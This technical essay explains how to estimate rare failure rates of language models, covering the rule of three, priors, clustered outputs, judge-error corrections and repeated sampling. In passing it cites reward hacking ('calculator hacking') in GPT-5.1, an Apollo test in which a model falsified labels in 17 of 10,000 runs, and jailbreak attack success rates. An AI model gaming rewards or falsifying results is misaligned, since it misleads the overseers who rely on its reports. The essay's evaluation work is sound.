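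### When no failure turns up

After a test with no failures, the tester mostly wants an upper limit and can put the whole 5% on that side. The limit is the rate at which a clean run would have a 5% chance:

(1 − f)^n = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n · log(1 − f) = −2.996, and since log(1 − f) is close to −f for small f, the limit is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If none of 10,000 outputs fails, the upper limit is about 3 in 10,000. At that limit, a model that answers a billion queries a day from the same distribution would fail about 300,000 times a day.

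Doctors have used the rule for decades. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended it in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, when surgeons were reporting series of keyhole operations with no deaths or even no complications. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* says that drug regulators require the rule for side effects that no trial participant had, and that the result can make an unobserved side effect look more frequent than it is. A small test of a language model can exaggerate failures in the same way, because thirty outputs with no failures give an upper limit of about 10% however low the model's true failure rate is.

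The 3 corresponds to 95% confidence; for 99% it becomes 4.6. A tester who checks 20 categories of failure, as OpenAI did in its deployment simulations, and wants 95% confidence that all 20 limits hold at once can use 6/n as the limit for each. If the test produces failures, the one-sided 95% limit rises from 3/n to 4.7/n for one failure, 6.3/n for two and 7.8/n for three.

A test that allows no failures will often reject a model that meets the claim. Supporting a claim of "less than one in a million" takes three million outputs without a failure, but a model with a true failure rate of one in two million has only a 22% chance of passing. Even a model with a rate of one in ten million fails the test about a quarter of the time. To be likely to pass, a developer therefore has to build a much better model than the claim requires, or plan a larger test that tolerates a few failures.

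### How the prior decides the answer

A 95% confidence limit doesn't mean that the true rate has a 95% probability of lying below it. It means that the method produces a limit above the true rate in at least 95% of repeated tests. To assign a probability to the rate itself, the tester needs a prior, a distribution that describes beliefs about f before the test. A common choice is the beta distribution, Beta(a, b), with density proportional to f^(a−1) · (1 − f)^(b−1). It acts roughly like a memory of a failures in a + b earlier outputs. After k failures in n new outputs, the updated distribution (the posterior) is

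Beta(a + k, b + n − k), with average (a + k)/(a + b + n).

When the sample contains a few failures, the usual vague priors give similar answers. For 3 failures in 10,000 outputs, the uniform prior Beta(1, 1) gives a 95% interval of 1.1 to 8.8 per 10,000, and the Jeffreys prior Beta(0.5, 0.5), another standard choice, gives 0.8 to 8.0. When the sample contains no failures, the estimate depends mostly on the prior. The following figures assume a billion queries a day and a sample of 10,000 outputs with no failures.

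| Prior | Average failures a day | 95% upper limit on failures a day |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform, Beta(1, 1) | 100,000 | 300,000 |
| Jeffreys, Beta(0.5, 0.5) | 50,000 | 192,000 |
| Beta(1, 999,999), like one failure in a million earlier outputs | 990 | 2,970 |

Before the test, the third prior already gave an average of 1,000 failures a day, so 10,000 clean outputs changed it by 1%.

Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, give a medical example. An established contrast agent for X-rays causes a serious reaction in 15 of every 10,000 patients, and none of the first 167 patients to receive a new agent has reacted. The rule of three puts the upper limit at 1.8%. With a prior that is centred on the old agent's risk and puts a 95% probability on the new risk being less than five times that, the limit drops to 0.11%. They argue that the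 vague priors are unreasonable in such a case, since a symmetric prior puts a 50% probability on more than half of all patients reacting.

By the same logic, a developer could base the prior for a new model on its predecessor's failure rate. This seems sensible for failures whose rates change slowly between models. It would have been badly wrong for calculator hacking, a failure that OpenAI found was new in GPT-5.1. A tester who uses such a prior should also report the estimate under a vaguer prior, so that readers can see how much of the estimate comes from the test data.

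Winkler and colleagues also warn against using an upper limit as a cautious estimate in further calculations. The newborn daughter of one of them was the first baby to test positive in a screening programme for rare metabolic disorders, after about 13,000 correct negatives. Her chance of having the disorder was about 2% if the test's false-alarm rate was set to the rule-of-three limit, and about 5% if it was set to their posterior mean. The upper limit therefore made the disorder, which she did have, look less likely. Similarly, a developer who uses an upper limit for an old model's failure rate when comparing it with a new model makes the new one look better.

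### The limits of testing alone

Engineers confronted these numbers long before language models existed. Civil aircraft had to meet a requirement of less than one catastrophic failure condition per billion hours, and manufacturers wanted to put software in the controls. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked what a period of perfect operation can show. Starting from a flat prior on the failure rate per hour, they found that after t₀ hours without failure,

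P(no failure in the next t hours) = t₀/(t₀ + t).

The chance of another failure-free period of the same length is therefore only 50%. Similarly, with a uniform prior on f, the probability that the next m outputs are all failure-free after n failure-free outputs is (n + 1)/(n + m + 1). After 10,000 failure-free outputs, the next 10,000 have a 50% chance of being failure-free, and the next billion have a 1 in 100,000 chance.

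A more optimistic prior helps only if it already assumes the conclusion. Littlewood and Strigini considered a system that had run for 1,000 hours without failure and asked what an observer must have believed beforehand to give it a 50% chance of running for another million. In one of their examples, the observer had to start with a 46% probability that the system would run for a million hours, so the test raised the observer's confidence by only about four percentage points.

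They were equally sceptical about relying on a developer's record. If n earlier products have all met a target, and the observer initially knows nothing about the developer's success rate, the next product has a probability of (n + 1)/(n + 2) of meeting it. For a company whose last five models all met its safety target, the next model's chance would be 6/7, or 86%, and even this assumes that the new model resembles the old ones.

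Finding and fixing failures brings diminishing returns, because the most frequent faults show up first. Littlewood and Strigini report that in one command and control system, total testing time rose twelvefold between the 40th and the 130th failure, while the estimated average time to the next failure rose less than fourfold. They also cite data from large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in about 5,000 years of running. A fix can also introduce new faults, so confidence in the repaired program has to come from another long run without failures. Retraining changes a language model far more diffusely than a patch changes a program, so failure-free outputs from the old model are even weaker evidence about the retrained one.

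In the same year, the NASA engineers Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculated how long it would take to test for a failure probability of one in a billion per ten-hour flight. At that rate, the average time to a failure is ten billion hours, which is more than a million years on one machine or 114 years on 10,000. They allowed one exception, for systems that rarely receive inputs in use but can process them quickly in a test. A system that receives one input a month and takes a tenth of a second to test each one would need only 16 days of testing.

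Language models are closer to this exception than flight controls are, because testers can run many copies at once. An upper limit of one failure in a billion would require about three billion clean outputs, which is three days of traffic at a billion queries a day. A large developer could generate that many, though it would be very expensive. Labelling them accurately would be harder, because a judge that mislabels one output in 10,000 would make about 100,000 errors for every real failure if the true rate were one in a billion. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, described a similar problem in ordinary software. Faster computers had made very long simulated tests feasible, so the main doubt was now whether the test environment and the program that checks the answers could be trusted. They also objected to being credited with a fixed limit, such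 as one failure in 10,000 demands, because the limit depends on the system and the evidence.

### Outputs that fail together

Everything so far assumes independent outputs, but test sets often produce groups of related outputs, such as responses to many versions of one template, to several messages from one user, or to the same query sampled repeatedly. If one output in a group fails, the others are more likely to fail, so each adds less information than an output from an unrelated query would.

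For groups of m outputs, let ρ be the correlation between two outputs in the same group, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if they always fail or succeed together. The variance of the number of failures in a group is

m · f(1 − f) + m(m − 1) · ρ · f(1 − f).

Dividing by the variance for independent outputs, m · f(1 − f), gives the design effect:

1 + (m − 1)ρ.

The effective sample size is the number of outputs divided by the design effect. With 100 queries, 100 outputs each and ρ = 0.1, the design effect is 10.9, so the 10,000 outputs estimate the failure rate about as precisely as 917 independent ones would. Sampling more outputs for the same 100 queries cannot raise the effective sample size above 100/ρ, or 1,000.

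When the groups are repeated outputs to one query, ρ is the variance of the failure probability across queries, divided by f(1 − f). It is 0 for the imaginary model A, whose queries all carry the same small risk, and 1 for model B, whose queries each always fail or never fail. For model C, where one query in 1,000 fails half the time and causes most of the failures, ρ is about 0.37, so 100 outputs to each of 100 queries estimate f only as precisely as about 270 independent outputs would.

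Miller recommends clustered standard errors, a method from the social sciences that doesn't require a separate estimate of ρ. With s for the score of an output (1 for a failure, 0 otherwise) and s̄ for the average score, the formula is

standard error = (1/n) · √(sum over groups of (sum of s − s̄ within the group)²).

When deviations within a group have the same sign, they add up before the squaring, which makes the clustered standard error larger. For Anthropic models on DROP, a reading test with several questions about each passage, the clustered standard error was 3.05 times the ordinary one, which corresponds to a design effect of about 9. The ratio was 1.88 on a set of mathematics problems translated into several languages and 1.10 on another reading test. According to *evalci* (2026), a Python library for such calculations, these statistical methods are decades old but have been neglected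 for lack of a standard tool.

Clustered standard errors still depend on the normal approximation, so they are unreliable when there are few failures or few groups. In simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, only a Bayesian model that let the success rate vary between groups gave intervals with the right coverage at every sample size. The comparison favoured that model because the simulated data came from the same equations, but this advantage doesn't explain the shortcomings of the clustered standard errors.

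A tester can't estimate ρ from a test with no failures. Suppose 100 queries with 100 outputs each produce no failures. If the outputs are independent, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 3 in 10,000 on the failure rate. If each query either always fails or never fails, the tester has only 100 independent observations, and the limit is 3 in 100. The second limit is valid for any ρ if the tester drew the queries independently, so a careful tester would report that one.

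Real failures do cluster. Kim and colleagues generated about 100,000 versions of each of several school mathematics problems by changing the names and numbers, and counted a version as a failure when the majority vote over several outputs was wrong. In a problem about juggling, 82% of the failures of gpt-oss-20b-low involved the fraction 2/7. In two other problems, a single value accounted for 86% of the failures of Qwen2.5-Math-7B and 81% of those of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. Because the vote filters out occasional errors, the clustering is stronger than it would be for single outputs.

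Such a concentration doesn't invalidate the binomial formulas if the tester draws versions at random and makes a claim only about that problem. It matters when the tester uses a few templates to represent a wider population. For example, Apollo's test of Astra found 17 cases of falsified labels in 10,000 runs of one simulated research task. The Clopper–Pearson interval of 0.10% to 0.27% applies only to that task, because the test sampled no other research tasks.

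Shared causes also undermine calculations that multiply small probabilities. Suppose a model produces a harmful answer to one query in 10,000, and a filter misses one harmful answer in 1,000 when tested on ordinary examples. If the two errors are independent, a harmful answer gets through once in ten million queries. If the odd phrasing that causes the harmful answers also causes the filter to miss them, the rate could be as high as one in 10,000. Separately written programs can also fail together, which makes a majority vote among three less reliable than aircraft engineers once hoped. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment by Knight and Leveson, who ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs and found far more coincident failures than independence predicts. Littlewood and Strigini attribute this partly to some inputs being harder than others for every version.

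### How deployment counts vary

If the failure rate f is known and N future outputs fail independently, the number of failures has mean Nf and standard deviation about √(Nf). At a billion queries a day and a failure rate of one in 100,000, that means an average of 10,000 failures a day, with a standard deviation of about 100. Real counts are much less predictable, for two reasons.

One source of uncertainty is that the tester doesn't know the failure rate f. After 3 failures in 10,000 outputs, a uniform prior on f gives an expected 400,000 failures a day at a billion queries a day. The binomial formula gives a standard deviation of about 630 for a known f, but the uncertainty about f gives one of about 200,000, and the 95% range runs from 109,000 to 877,000 failures a day. The error in the estimate of f has the same sign every day, so if there are 800,000 failures on the first day, there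 will probably be about as many on the second.

The other reason is that a common cause can raise or lower the failure probability of many outputs at once. A change to the system prompt, a broken tool or a prompt that spreads on social media can do this. With N outputs exposed to the same cause, the variance of the count is

Nf(1 − f) · [1 + (N − 1)ρ],

which is the design effect again, with the whole day's traffic as one group. A correlation of one in a million adds 1% to the variance in a test of 10,000 outputs, far too little to notice. Over a billion outputs it multiplies the variance by about 1,000, and the standard deviation in the example above rises from 100 to about 3,200 failures a day.

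A tester can also misjudge the average when bad days are rare. For example, a service with a million queries a day might have 50 failures on 90% of days and 550 on the other 10%, which occur at random, for an average of 100 a day. The binomial formula predicts between 80 and 120 failures on 95% of days, but almost no day falls in that range. If the tester samples traffic from a single week, that week has a 48% chance of containing no bad day. A million outputs from such a week would produce about 50 failures and a 95% interval of roughly 0.4 to 0.7 per 10,000, which excludes the true average of 1 per 10,000. Collecting ten million outputs from the same week would narrow the interval around the wrong value, while a smaller sample spread over several months would probably include some bad days.

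## Correcting for the judge's errors

The calculations so far assume that every label is correct. Real judges miss some failures and flag some good outputs, and when failures are rare, the incorrect flags can easily outnumber the correct ones.

A judge's sensitivity, s, is the probability that it flags a failure. Its specificity, c, is the probability that it passes a good output, so its false-flag rate is 1 − c. Suppose one output in 10,000 is a failure, and the judge catches 90% of failures and wrongly flags 0.1% of good outputs. In a million outputs, the judge then flags about 90 of the 100 failures and about 1,000 of the 999,900 good outputs. The raw rate is about 1,090 in a million, about 11 times the true rate, and only 8% of the flags are right.

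Specificity affects the number of flags more than sensitivity does because almost all the outputs are good. Lowering the sensitivity from 90% to 50% would reduce the number of flags only from 1,090 to 1,050, while raising the specificity from 99.9% to 99.99% would reduce it to 190. For at least half the flags to be right, the ratio s/(1 − c) must be at least (1 − f)/f. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026), which is about predicting violent crime, gives a minimum ratio of 99 for an event with a 1% rate. For a rate of one in 10,000, the minimum is 9,999, but the ratio for the judge in the example is 900.

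False flags also hide progress. If the developer halved the true failure rate, the raw rate would fall by only 4%.

### The Rogan–Gladen correction

Let q be the probability that the judge flags a random output. Flags come from failures and from good outputs, so

q = s · f + (1 − c)(1 − f) = (1 − c) + (s + c − 1) · f.

Solving for f gives

f = (q + c − 1)/(s + c − 1).

Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978 for disease screening, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends it for language-model judges. In the example, q is 0.0010899. Subtracting the false-flag rate of 0.001 leaves 0.0000899, and dividing by 0.899 gives 0.0001, the true rate.

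The correction works only if the tester knows the specificity very precisely, because it subtracts two nearly equal numbers. If the specificity is really 99.90%, a tester who believes it is 99.91% gets an estimate of 2.1 failures per 10,000, and one who believes it is 99.89% gets −0.1. An error of 0.01 percentage points moves the estimate by 1.1 per 10,000, which is more than the failure rate itself. Errors in sensitivity matter much less. A tester who puts it at 80% when it is really 90% gets 1.13 per 10,000.

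Negative estimates are common in practice, as *Sensitivity and specificity in prevalence studies* (Izbicki, Diniz and Bastos, 2020) points out for Covid surveys. An estimate is negative when the sample contains fewer flags than the assumed false-flag rate alone would produce.

A single label can greatly change a corrected estimate. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) gives a medical example, a survey in which 12 of 225 pregnant women (5.3%) tested positive for HIV. The estimate of the test's specificity came from 32 people without HIV, one of whom tested positive. The corrected prevalence was 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. If that person had tested negative, the corrected prevalence would have been 5.7%.

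### Uncertainty about the judge

Testers usually estimate s and c from a calibration set, which both people and the judge label. If the judge labels n outputs, and the calibration set contains m₁ failures and m₀ good outputs, the variance of the corrected estimate is approximately

[q(1 − q)/n + f² · s(1 − s)/m₁ + (1 − f)² · c(1 − c)/m₀] / (s + c − 1)².

With a million outputs and a judge whose error rates are known exactly, the standard error in the example is 0.37 per 10,000, and the 95% interval runs from about 0.3 to 1.7 per 10,000. If the tester instead estimates the judge's specificity from 10,000 good outputs, the standard error rises to 3.5 per 10,000 and the interval runs from −5.9 to 7.9. The calibration set then accounts for 99% of the variance, so labelling more outputs with the judge would barely narrow the interval.

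A small calibration set can also make the judge look more accurate than it is. With 1,000 good outputs, there is a 37% chance that the judge flags none of them. The formula then treats the specificity as perfect and leaves all 1,000 false flags in the estimate. Lee and colleagues guard against this by adding one imaginary correct label and one imaginary mistake to each calibration count. Their intervals had close to 95% coverage in simulations, but the lowest nonzero failure rate they simulated was 5%. At a failure rate of one in 10,000, adding an imaginary mistake to ten real ones in 10,000 labels changes the estimate by about as much as the failure rate itself.

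According to *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification*, several other common intervals, including Clopper–Pearson, treat sensitivity and specificity as known. Rogan and Gladen's interval allows for uncertainty in both but performs poorly because it relies on a normal approximation.

The same uncertainty can make it impossible to certify a safe model. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a failure rate is below a limit by converting the limit into a maximum number of flags. If the limit is 2 failures per 10,000 and the judge's error rates are known exactly, the model in the example passes if it gets fewer than about 1,120 flags in a million outputs, which it probably will. If the judge's specificity is instead estimated from 10,000 good outputs, ten of which it wrongly flagged, the maximum drops to about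 660. Even a model that never fails would then not pass, because it would get about 1,000 flags.

To reach a relative standard error of 10% with this correction, people would have to label about 12 million good outputs to measure the judge's specificity. They could get the same precision without the judge by labelling a million random outputs. Lee and colleagues derive a general condition for when a calibrated judge beats human labels alone. If the judge is equally accurate on failures and good outputs, it needs an accuracy of about 85% when half the outputs are failures, but about 99.99% when one in 10,000 is.

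### Human review and second judges

People's time is much better spent on the outputs that the judge flags. In the example, they read 1,090 outputs and confirm about 90 failures, which gives

f = confirmed failures / (n · s) = 90 / (1,000,000 × 0.9) = 1 in 10,000.

The specificity no longer appears in the formula, and uncertainty about the sensitivity, s, has a limited effect on the estimate. For example, if the judge caught 45 of 50 known failures, the 95% interval for s is 78% to 97%, so 90 confirmed failures imply a total of 93 to 115. However, the known failures may be easier to catch than those in real traffic, especially if a similar judge found them.

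Reviewers make mistakes too. In a comment under *Disempowerment patterns in real world AI usage*, a reader guesses that their chance of misreading a harmless conversation as deeply manipulative is above one in 1,000. At a rate of one in 1,000, a reviewer who read all million outputs would add 1,000 false failures, as many as the judge does. Reading only the flagged outputs would add about one, or probably a few more, because flagged outputs tend to look bad.

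People can estimate how many failures the judge missed by checking a random sample of unflagged outputs. This takes many checks because only ten of the 998,910 unflagged outputs are failures. A sample of 10,000 has about a 10% chance of including any. If it includes none, the upper limit from the rule of three is still about 300 missed failures in the million, more than three times the number confirmed. To lower that limit to 90, people would have to check about 33,000 outputs and find no failures.

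A second judge costs less than human reviewers. If it has the same error rates as the first and errs independently, both judges will flag about 81 real failures and one output that isn't a failure. If it instead repeats half of the first judge's false flags, about 500 of those false flags will remain.

Judges seem to share mistakes. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared four automated safety judges with human labels on 6,642 answers to harmful requests. One judge was right on only 17% of the answers that the other three had all mislabelled. For several kinds of request, the judges agreed almost unanimously and were consistently wrong. Their overall accuracy was close to chance. However, another judge had already flagged every answer in the set, so these were hard cases, and the judges would do much better on ordinary traffic.

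Changing the judge may affect rankings of models less than it affects rates. When Sheahan and Carroll replaced the judge in their comparison of 15 models, only 5 of the 105 pairs changed order. Both judges were OpenAI models, though, so they may have had the same biases.

### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference combines a large number of machine labels with a small random sample of human ones. With m human labels, the estimate is

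f = (failure rate in the human labels) + λ · (flag rate in the n machine-labelled outputs − flag rate in the m human-labelled outputs).

The second term adjusts for luck in the human sample. If the m outputs happen to contain unusually few flags, they probably contain unusually few failures as well, so the term raises the estimate. The number λ controls the size of this adjustment. For any fixed λ, the estimate is unbiased however bad the judge is, as long as both samples come from the same population.

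The original method sets λ to 1, while a later version, PPI++, chooses λ to minimise the variance. In *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) proved that for yes-or-no labels, even the original method has a smaller variance than the Rogan–Gladen correction in large samples. One can use their formulas to compare the methods on the example of a million outputs and a true rate of 1 per 10,000.

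| Method | Outputs that people label | Standard error, per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Rogan–Gladen, sensitivity known | 10,000 good outputs | 3.5 |
| Prediction-powered inference, λ = 1 | 10,000 at random | 3.2 |
| Human labels alone | 10,000 at random | 1.0 |
| Prediction-powered inference, best λ (0.08) | 10,000 at random | 0.96 |
| Review of every flag, sensitivity known | 1,090 flagged outputs | 0.11 |

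The best λ is small because so few flags are right, so the machine labels reduce the number of human labels needed by only about 7%. The method helps more with quantities that are not rare. Divekar (2026), in *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference*, added a language model's judgments to 30 human annotations of search results and cut the standard error by 21%, about as much as 18 more human annotations would have.

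*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) estimates the failure rate together with the judge's sensitivity and specificity, and restricts the last two to ranges that fit the human labels. A version that lets the judge's error rates vary with its confidence had up to 30% lower mean squared error than the best rival method. This improvement is useful but small compared with the increase in variance in the example, where the Rogan–Gladen correction has 12 times the variance of human labels alone.

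Prediction-powered inference needs a calibration set with the same share of failures as the traffic. The Rogan–Gladen correction does not, as long as the judge's error rates are the same on both, so a tester can add known failures to the calibration set to measure the judge's sensitivity.

But the judge's error rates often differ between models. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) measured Youden's J (s + c − 1) for a judge of answers to biology questions and found 0.09 for one model's answers and 0.38 for another's. Using one calibration for both models could produce a confident estimate that the better model was worse. Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model, and the difference between models, with intervals. When failures are rare, even a high J doesn't guarantee a useful correction. In the example, J is 0.90, higher than any value in Fiedler's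 biology and mathematics tests, but the correction is still useless with 10,000 calibration labels.

### Rates from production traffic

Companies have published rates low enough for a judge's errors to matter. In October 2025, OpenAI reported possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.01% of messages, signs of suicidal thoughts in 0.05%, and signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT in 0.03%. A judge that wrongly flagged one in 10,000 messages for psychosis or mania could produce that entire 0.01%.

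OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that detecting a useful share of such conversations means tolerating some false positives. The announcement gives no sensitivity or specificity, so readers cannot correct the figures themselves. Expert labels wouldn't remove all the uncertainty either, since clinicians who rated the model's responses agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time.

The announcement also says that an update reduced undesirable responses in difficult mental-health conversations by 65% in production traffic. If that figure compares raw flag rates and the false-flag rate stayed constant, at most 35% of the original flags were false. This is some evidence that most of them were correct, but the updated model may also write in a style that triggers fewer false flags.

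In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude. One model screened out irrelevant conversations, and a stronger one rated the rest on a four-level scale from "none" to "severe". The stronger model rated 0.076% of conversations as having severe potential to distort the user's view of reality, for example by confirming a delusion. There were signs that a distortion had occurred in 0.048% of conversations (95% interval 0.045% to 0.052%). This interval covers only sampling error. An error of 0.01 percentage points in the judge's specificity would move the estimate by more than the interval's width.

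The validation was too coarse to rule out such an error. More than 95% of the judge's ratings were within one level of a human rating, but this test counts a moderate case rated as severe as agreement. If 1% of conversations were moderate and the judge rated one in twenty of them as severe, the severe rate would rise by 0.05 percentage points, about two thirds of the published 0.076%. The estimate could also be too low, because the screening step lost slightly over 10% of the relevant conversations and users may never mention a harm they suffered later. Sharma and colleagues therefore consider their estimates of actual distortion a likely lower bound, but false flags could outweigh these omissions.

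### False tails and hidden ones

Even a perfect correction of the average can leave the distribution across queries badly wrong. For a query x with its own sensitivity s(x) and specificity c(x), the probability of a flag is

s(x) · p(x) + (1 − c(x)) · (1 − p(x)).

An average false-flag rate of 0.1% could mean that the judge wrongly flags one output in 1,000 on every query. It could also mean that the judge wrongly flags every output on one query in 1,000, perhaps because the query quotes offensive language, and wrongly flags nothing else. In the second case, a model that never fails would look exactly like the imaginary model B, which always fails on one query in 1,000. Sampling that one query 100 times would produce 100 false flags and make the false result look more certain.

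Missed failures can hide a real tail in the same way. In the imaginary model C, a single query causes most of the failures. If the judge doesn't recognise that type of failure, the measured failure rate drops from 0.00068 to 0.00018, and the highest measured failure probability drops from 0.5 to 0.01.

Judges make more errors on some queries than on others. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, keeping only the 41 requests that were easiest to judge raised average accuracy from below 60% to 70%.

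Searching for the worst queries makes false flags more likely to dominate the results. Suppose a tester sends 10,000 queries 100 times each to a model that never fails, and the judge wrongly flags 0.1% of outputs at random. About 950 queries will have at least one flag, and the worst will probably have three, so its failure probability will appear to be 3%. The same effect inflates the measured success rate of attacks that make many attempts. In one comparison described in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, an attack that tries many variations of each request had the highest reported success rate, but the lowest after a correction for false flags.

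People can catch queries that the judge wrongly rated as high-risk by reading a few outputs from each query at the top of the ranking. Labeling five outputs from each of the top 100 queries requires only 500 labels. This doesn't help with dangerous queries that the judge ranked at the bottom, which only a random check or a different kind of judge could find.

A capped severity scale hides how much harm varies within the tail, even if the judge applies it perfectly. On the scale that Sharma and colleagues used, a conversation that confirms a harmless conspiracy theory and one that persuades someone to stop essential medical treatment could both count as severe. The worst case might be ten times or 10,000 times as harmful as a typical severe one and still get the same label. To measure the difference, someone has to score the severe cases again on a scale without a maximum, such as money lost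 or days spent in hospital.

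## Sampling each query many times

One output per query isn't enough to distinguish two models with the same failure rate, even if every query to model A carries the same small risk and all of model B's failures come from one query in 1,000. Each additional output per query reveals one more fact about how failure probabilities vary between queries.

### What k outputs per query reveal

Suppose a tester draws n queries at random, collects k independent outputs for each and labels them correctly. A query with failure probability p produces exactly j failures with probability C(k, j) · p^j · (1 − p)^(k−j), where C(k, j) is the number of ways to choose j outputs out of k. The tester doesn't know p, so the data depend on the average of this expression over the query distribution:

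P(j failures in k outputs) = C(k, j) · average of [p^j · (1 − p)^(k−j)].

With k = 1, the probability of a failure is the average of p, which is the failure rate f. Since the queries are independent, f determines the distribution of the whole data set, and a larger n only gives a better estimate of f.

For larger k, multiplying out (1 − p)^(k−j) gives a sum of powers of p, none higher than p^k. The data therefore depend only on the averages of p, p², and so on up to p^k. Statisticians call these the first k moments of the distribution. The tester can estimate all of them. Any j outputs to a query all fail with probability p^j, so if X is the number of failures for a query, then

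average over queries of C(X, j) / C(k, j)

is an unbiased estimate of the average of p^j. This is the estimator that Tian, Kong and Valiant (2017), in *Learning Populations of Parameters*, used to recover a whole distribution from a few trials per member.

Two outputs per query are enough to tell models A and B apart. The average of p² is one in a million for A and one in 1,000 for B. If the tester sends each of 5,000 queries twice, about five of model B's queries will fail both times, and almost certainly none of model A's will.

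Two outputs say much less about the worst queries. Consider two more imaginary models, D and E.

| | Model D | Model E |
|---|---|---|
| Queries that sometimes fail | 1% fail with probability 0.1 | 1.5% fail with probability 0.05, and 0.1% with probability 0.25 |
| Average of p | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Average of p² | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| Queries that fail three times out of three, per million | 10 | 17.5 |

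The worst queries fail two and a half times as often in E as in D, but sampling two outputs per query cannot distinguish these models, however many queries are used. With three outputs per query, distinguishing them takes roughly a million queries.

Tian and colleagues also proved how accurate any such estimate can be. They measured the error by the earth mover's distance, which is the smallest average shift in the failure probabilities that would turn the estimated distribution into the true one. If the tester uses each query's observed failure rate, the error shrinks like 1/√k, however many queries there are. A better method reduces the error to the order of 1/k, and no method can guarantee an error below 1/(4k), which is 0.0025 for k = 100. When failures are rare, such a guarantee is of little use, because an estimate that no query ever fails has an error of only f, or 0.001 for all the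 models above.

F. M. Lord faced this problem in the 1960s, when he wanted to infer the spread of ability among people who had each answered a few test questions. In *Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Learning Populations of Parameters*, Vinayak, Kong and colleagues (2019) analysed a method from that literature that searches all distributions on the interval from 0 to 1 for one that makes the observed counts most probable. They proved that its error shrinks at the best possible rate when there are many more queries than outputs per query. However, several distributions can fit the counts equally well, and their tails may differ.

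### The beta-binomial model

Testers often avoid this ambiguity by assuming a shape. The beta-binomial model assumes that failure probabilities follow a beta distribution, Beta(α, β), which here describes real variation between queries and not a tester's beliefs. The probability of s failures in k outputs is then

P(s) = C(k, s) · B(s + α, k − s + β) / B(α, β),

where B is the beta function, the constant that makes the beta density add up to 1. The tester chooses the α and β that make the observed counts most probable. The failure rate is α/(α + β), and the correlation between two outputs to the same query is 1/(α + β + 1). The share of queries with no failure in k outputs is

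[β/(α + β)] · [(β + 1)/(α + β + 1)] · … · [(β + k − 1)/(α + β + k − 1)].

Two parameters, α and β, therefore predict the results of any amount of further sampling. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) estimated them for 16 language models that each attempted 99 programming problems five times. Both were far below 1 in every fit, which implies that most problems had a success probability near 0 or 1.

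The first two moments determine α and β, and the rest of the distribution follows from the assumed beta shape. Matching the moments of models D and E gives α = 0.0091 and β = 9.08 for both. According to this fit, about one query in 290,000 fails more than half the time. Neither model has any such query, so that part of the tail comes entirely from the assumed shape. A beta distribution also has no separate group of queries that never fail or always fail, which real models may well have.

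### What repeated sampling has found

Angell and colleagues tested five open models by sampling each of 313 harmful requests 10,000 times. All five failed on far more requests than they did when judged by a single output at temperature zero.

| Model | Requests with a harmful output, one output at temperature zero | At least one harmful output in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
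| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

More sampling also changed the ranking. Angell and colleagues report that the 8B Llama model answered fewer requests harmfully than Qwen in small samples, but more after 1,000 outputs per request. Both rankings can be correct, because an attacker with one attempt faces a different risk of being refused than one with 10,000.

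The last column also includes the judge's errors. A judge that wrongly flagged one output in 50,000 would flag 18% of perfectly safe requests at least once in 10,000 outputs, which could account for all of Olmo's figure. That error rate can't explain Llama's 74.0%, unless the judge makes far more mistakes on Llama's style of answer.

In *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (September 2026), Broadwater and Broadwater asked how much a small number of outputs misses. They sent 5,694 queries from AIRBench, a safety benchmark based on regulations and company policies, to two small models at a temperature of 0.2. They collected five outputs per query, then 150 more in a separate run.

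| | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3n E4B |
|---|---|---|
| Failure rate, 5 outputs per query | 7.50% | 0.63% |
| Failure rate, 150 outputs per query | 7.54% | 0.63% |
| Queries with a failure in 5 outputs | 771 | 84 |
| Queries with a failure in 150 outputs | 1,554 | 290 |
| Queries with no failure in 5 outputs | 4,923 | 5,610 |
| Of these, queries that failed in the longer run | 790 (16.0%) | 214 (3.8%) |

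The failure rate barely moved because five outputs per query already estimate the average without bias. But the number of queries known to fail roughly doubled for Qwen and more than tripled for Gemma. Some of the 790 hidden failures may be false flags, since the judge agreed with a human on only 80% of 200 checked responses. If the judge's false-flag rate was the same for both models, though, false flags could have affected at most 3.8% of Qwen's clean queries, because a higher rate would have made Gemma's figure higher than it was.

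These figures can also be used to test the beta-binomial model. Fitting it to Qwen's five-output results (a failure rate of 7.50%, and 771 queries with a failure) gives α = 0.044 and β = 0.55. The fitted model predicts that about 1,460 queries will fail at least once in 150 outputs, compared with the actual 1,554. For Gemma, the same calculation predicts about 210, well below the actual 290. The Gemma fit uses only 84 failing queries, so chance may explain much of the gap.

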